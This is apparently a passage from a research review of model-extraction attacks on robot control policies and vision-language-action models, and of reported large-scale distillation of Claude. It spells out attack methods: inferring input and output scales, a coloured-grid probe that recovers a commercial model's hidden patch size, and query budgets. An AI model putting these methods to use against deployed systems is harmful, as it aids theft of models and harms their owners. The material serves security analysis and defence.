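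An attacker who only records normal operation can take as long as needed, because the machine keeps working. Feeding the controller invented states stops it from responding to the machine's real state, and the machine acts on the resulting outputs unless the attacker has disconnected the motors. Few operators would overlook 28 hours of this. The attack is more plausible against a spare controller on a workbench or a policy on a server, which may also respond faster than 50 times a second.

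The attacker may not have to repeat the search for every new version of the policy. Zhuang and colleagues point out that the estimated state distribution stays usable if the owner updates the policy without changing the distribution it trains on. The attacker would then need only the queries for the final surrogate. Those numbered about a million in the paper's main experiments and would take less than six hours at the same rate. Zhuang and colleagues add that the estimate could also reveal what types of sensor the owner uses.

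### Robot models served over an interface

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. If its developer offers it as an online service, customers must be able to send their own inputs, which is close to the access that Stealthy Imitation assumes.

Many such models are not worth extracting because anyone can download them. Of the 17 representative robot systems that Gong and colleagues list, eight are public, six are partly public and three (PaLM-E, RT-2 and Gemini Robotics) are closed. The list doesn't show whether outsiders can query the closed ones.

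Some of the inputs are easier for an attacker to produce than others. One policy described in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) receives two 224 by 224 pixel images, an instruction and eight numbers for the position of the arm and gripper. The attacker knows the range of the pixel values and can write a plausible instruction, so only the scale of the eight numbers is unknown. Public recordings of robots could also supply realistic images, much as ImageNet did for Knockoff Nets.

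A deployed system may return actions that are less exact than a Hopper policy's torques. OpenVLA, a public model, expresses each component of a movement as one of 256 values (*Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation*, 2026). This rounding would do little harm to behavioural cloning, but a gradient estimate like DFME's would often fail, as it does when a classifier returns only labels.

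### Answers without units

The attacker in Stealthy Imitation knows that actions lie between −1 and 1, but deployed systems often rescale these numbers before sending commands to the motors. In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, the controller multiplies position outputs by 0.05 metres and rotation outputs by 0.5 radians, so an output of 0.4 moves the robot's hand by 2 centimetres or turns it by 0.2 radians. OpenVLA and the π series of robot models take their scales from percentiles of the training data, according to *FAN* (2026).

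Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, worked out what happens when these scales are wrong. Let $z_i$ be one component of the network's output, and let $q_{01,i}$ and $q_{99,i}$ be the 1st and 99th percentiles of that component in the training data. The physical action is

$$a_i = q_{01,i} + z_i\,(q_{99,i}-q_{01,i})$$

If the network outputs 0.75 and the percentiles are −0.2 and 0.2, the action is $-0.2+0.75\times0.4=0.1$. With percentiles of −0.1 and 0.5, which might belong to a related dataset, the action is $-0.1+0.75\times0.6=0.35$. The same output from the same network therefore moves the robot three and a half times as far with the second pair of percentiles.

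Tai tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. He converted recorded demonstrations into normalised outputs, turned them back into actions with either the right percentiles or those of a related dataset, and replayed them from the same starting positions. He kept only demonstrations that succeeded with the right percentiles. These are the successes with one plausible wrong set, the percentiles of a dataset of longer tasks:

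| Task group | Right percentiles | A quarter of the way to the wrong ones | Halfway | Wrong percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 7 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| Spatial | 26 of 26 | 9 of 26 | 1 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

The replays probably overstate the danger for a working policy, because they repeat fixed outputs even after the hand misses the cup. A working policy acts on new observations, so it may correct part of the error. Tai limits the result to replays and makes no claim about real hardware.

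The result means that an attacker's surrogate can reproduce every answer from the interface and still fail on a robot. As with the inputs, the attacker is missing two numbers per component, but the output scale should be easier to find. An attacker with a robot of the same type can send a few commands, measure the movements and adjust the scale until the surrogate's movements make sense. If the interface returns physical commands instead of normalised outputs, the attacker can find the range from the answers, since queries far from the normal states tend to push a policy's outputs to their limits. The attacker could then rescale the answers to between −1 and 1 and proceed as Zhuang and colleagues do. Only an attacker who sees normalised outputs and has no robot of the same type cannot find the scale.

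### Recovering hidden preprocessing

An attacker can also infer scales and other preprocessing steps from ordinary answers. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) recovered such details from commercial GPT and Claude models that accept images. These models resize an image in ways the developers do not disclose, then cut it into square patches.

The attack shows the model pictures of a six-by-six grid of coloured cells and asks how many cells the grid has along each side. If the cell size is a multiple of the patch size, the lines between cells fall exactly between patches. Each patch then contains a single colour, so the model can't detect the lines and often miscounts. The attacker varies the cell size and infers the patch size $P$ from the spacing of the drops in accuracy.

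Some models first resize every image to a fixed size of $S$ by $S$ pixels. The attacker then places the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas, $L$ pixels wide, and measures the spacing $T$ between the drops:

$$T=\frac{PL}{S},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{S}{P}=\frac{L}{T}$$

If the drops on an 896-pixel canvas come every 28 pixels, the resized image is 32 patches wide. That fits 14-pixel patches in a 448-pixel image or 16-pixel patches in a 512-pixel image. To find out which, the attacker resizes test pictures to each candidate size before sending them. The right size should change the model's answers least, because the model's own resizing then leaves the picture unchanged.

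Hu and colleagues used 200 pictures per cell size and repeated each measurement six times, so testing 50 cell sizes would take 60,000 queries. That is about 1% of the queries Stealthy Imitation needed for Hopper. The attacker saw only the text of the answers.

The evidence applies only partly to controllers. Hu and colleagues knew how such models generally work and what a valid picture looks like, and they had to choose among a few common patch sizes, whereas a pressure sensor's scale can be any number. Still, an attacker might be able to detect some of a controller's preprocessing. If it clips each input to a fixed range, the attacker could find the limit by raising one input until the action stopped changing. The action would also stop changing if the policy's output had already reached its maximum, so the attacker would have to repeat the test from several starting states.

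### Research on robot security and reported thefts

Gong and colleagues do not include extraction among the categories of risk in their review. For the models themselves, they list tampering with training, misleading instructions, misleading images and misaligned goals as security risks, and leaks of personal or training data as privacy risks. The closest risks they list are attacks that use a robot model's behaviour to infer whether a recording was in its training data, or what a user prefers. These attacks reveal something about the policy without copying it.

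The omission is weak evidence that researchers in this area have paid extraction little attention. Gong and colleagues chose a representative set of papers, last updated in June 2026, and their published examples of search terms include neither "extraction" nor "stealing".

None of the extraction studies described so far documents a theft from a deployed machine. The researchers attacked policies they had trained themselves or, as with the Panda policies, taken from a public repository. Such thefts may still have happened, since a robot's maker may never see the queries.

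### Large-scale copying of language models

Developers of language models can detect extraction more easily, because every query passes through their servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of training their own models on answers from its model Claude. The company counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: more than 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. It identified the laboratories from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

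By September 2026 Anthropic had accused seven laboratories, according to The Hacker News's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, about nine times the total it gave in February for all three laboratories. The exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

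These numbers make the query budgets in the research look realistic for a service that sells access to anyone. The 151 million exchanges are three times the largest budget of Zhuang and colleagues. At the peak rate, 5 million queries would take less than two days. The load was spread across many accounts, each averaging about 860 exchanges a day. A single controller answering 50 times a second produces 4.3 million answers a day, more than the whole campaign did at its peak rate.

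The choice of queries matters just as much for policies. The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot sent Claude their own models' conversations with users, then trained on Claude's responses. This resembles DAgger, with the laboratories' own models as the surrogates. Some laboratories also bought recorded exchanges from resellers. In these cases the laboratories took their inputs from real use. An attacker copying a private controller would need recordings or a simulator to get such inputs.

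Language models are easier to copy than controllers in several ways. Anyone can write a valid prompt, so an attacker doesn't have to work out the input range. One answer can run to pages of text and include the steps of an argument, while a Hopper policy returns three numbers. The accused laboratories also already had capable models and wanted to improve them at particular skills, such as programming, so unlike a policy thief, they didn't need a complete replacement for the victim. Anthropic's figures count exchanges and don't measure how closely the resulting models match Claude.

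Anthropic's reported defence against distillation has no obvious equivalent for robot controllers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data that copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the working that precedes an answer. Customers can often use an answer without seeing that reasoning, but a robot needs every torque command its controller outputs.
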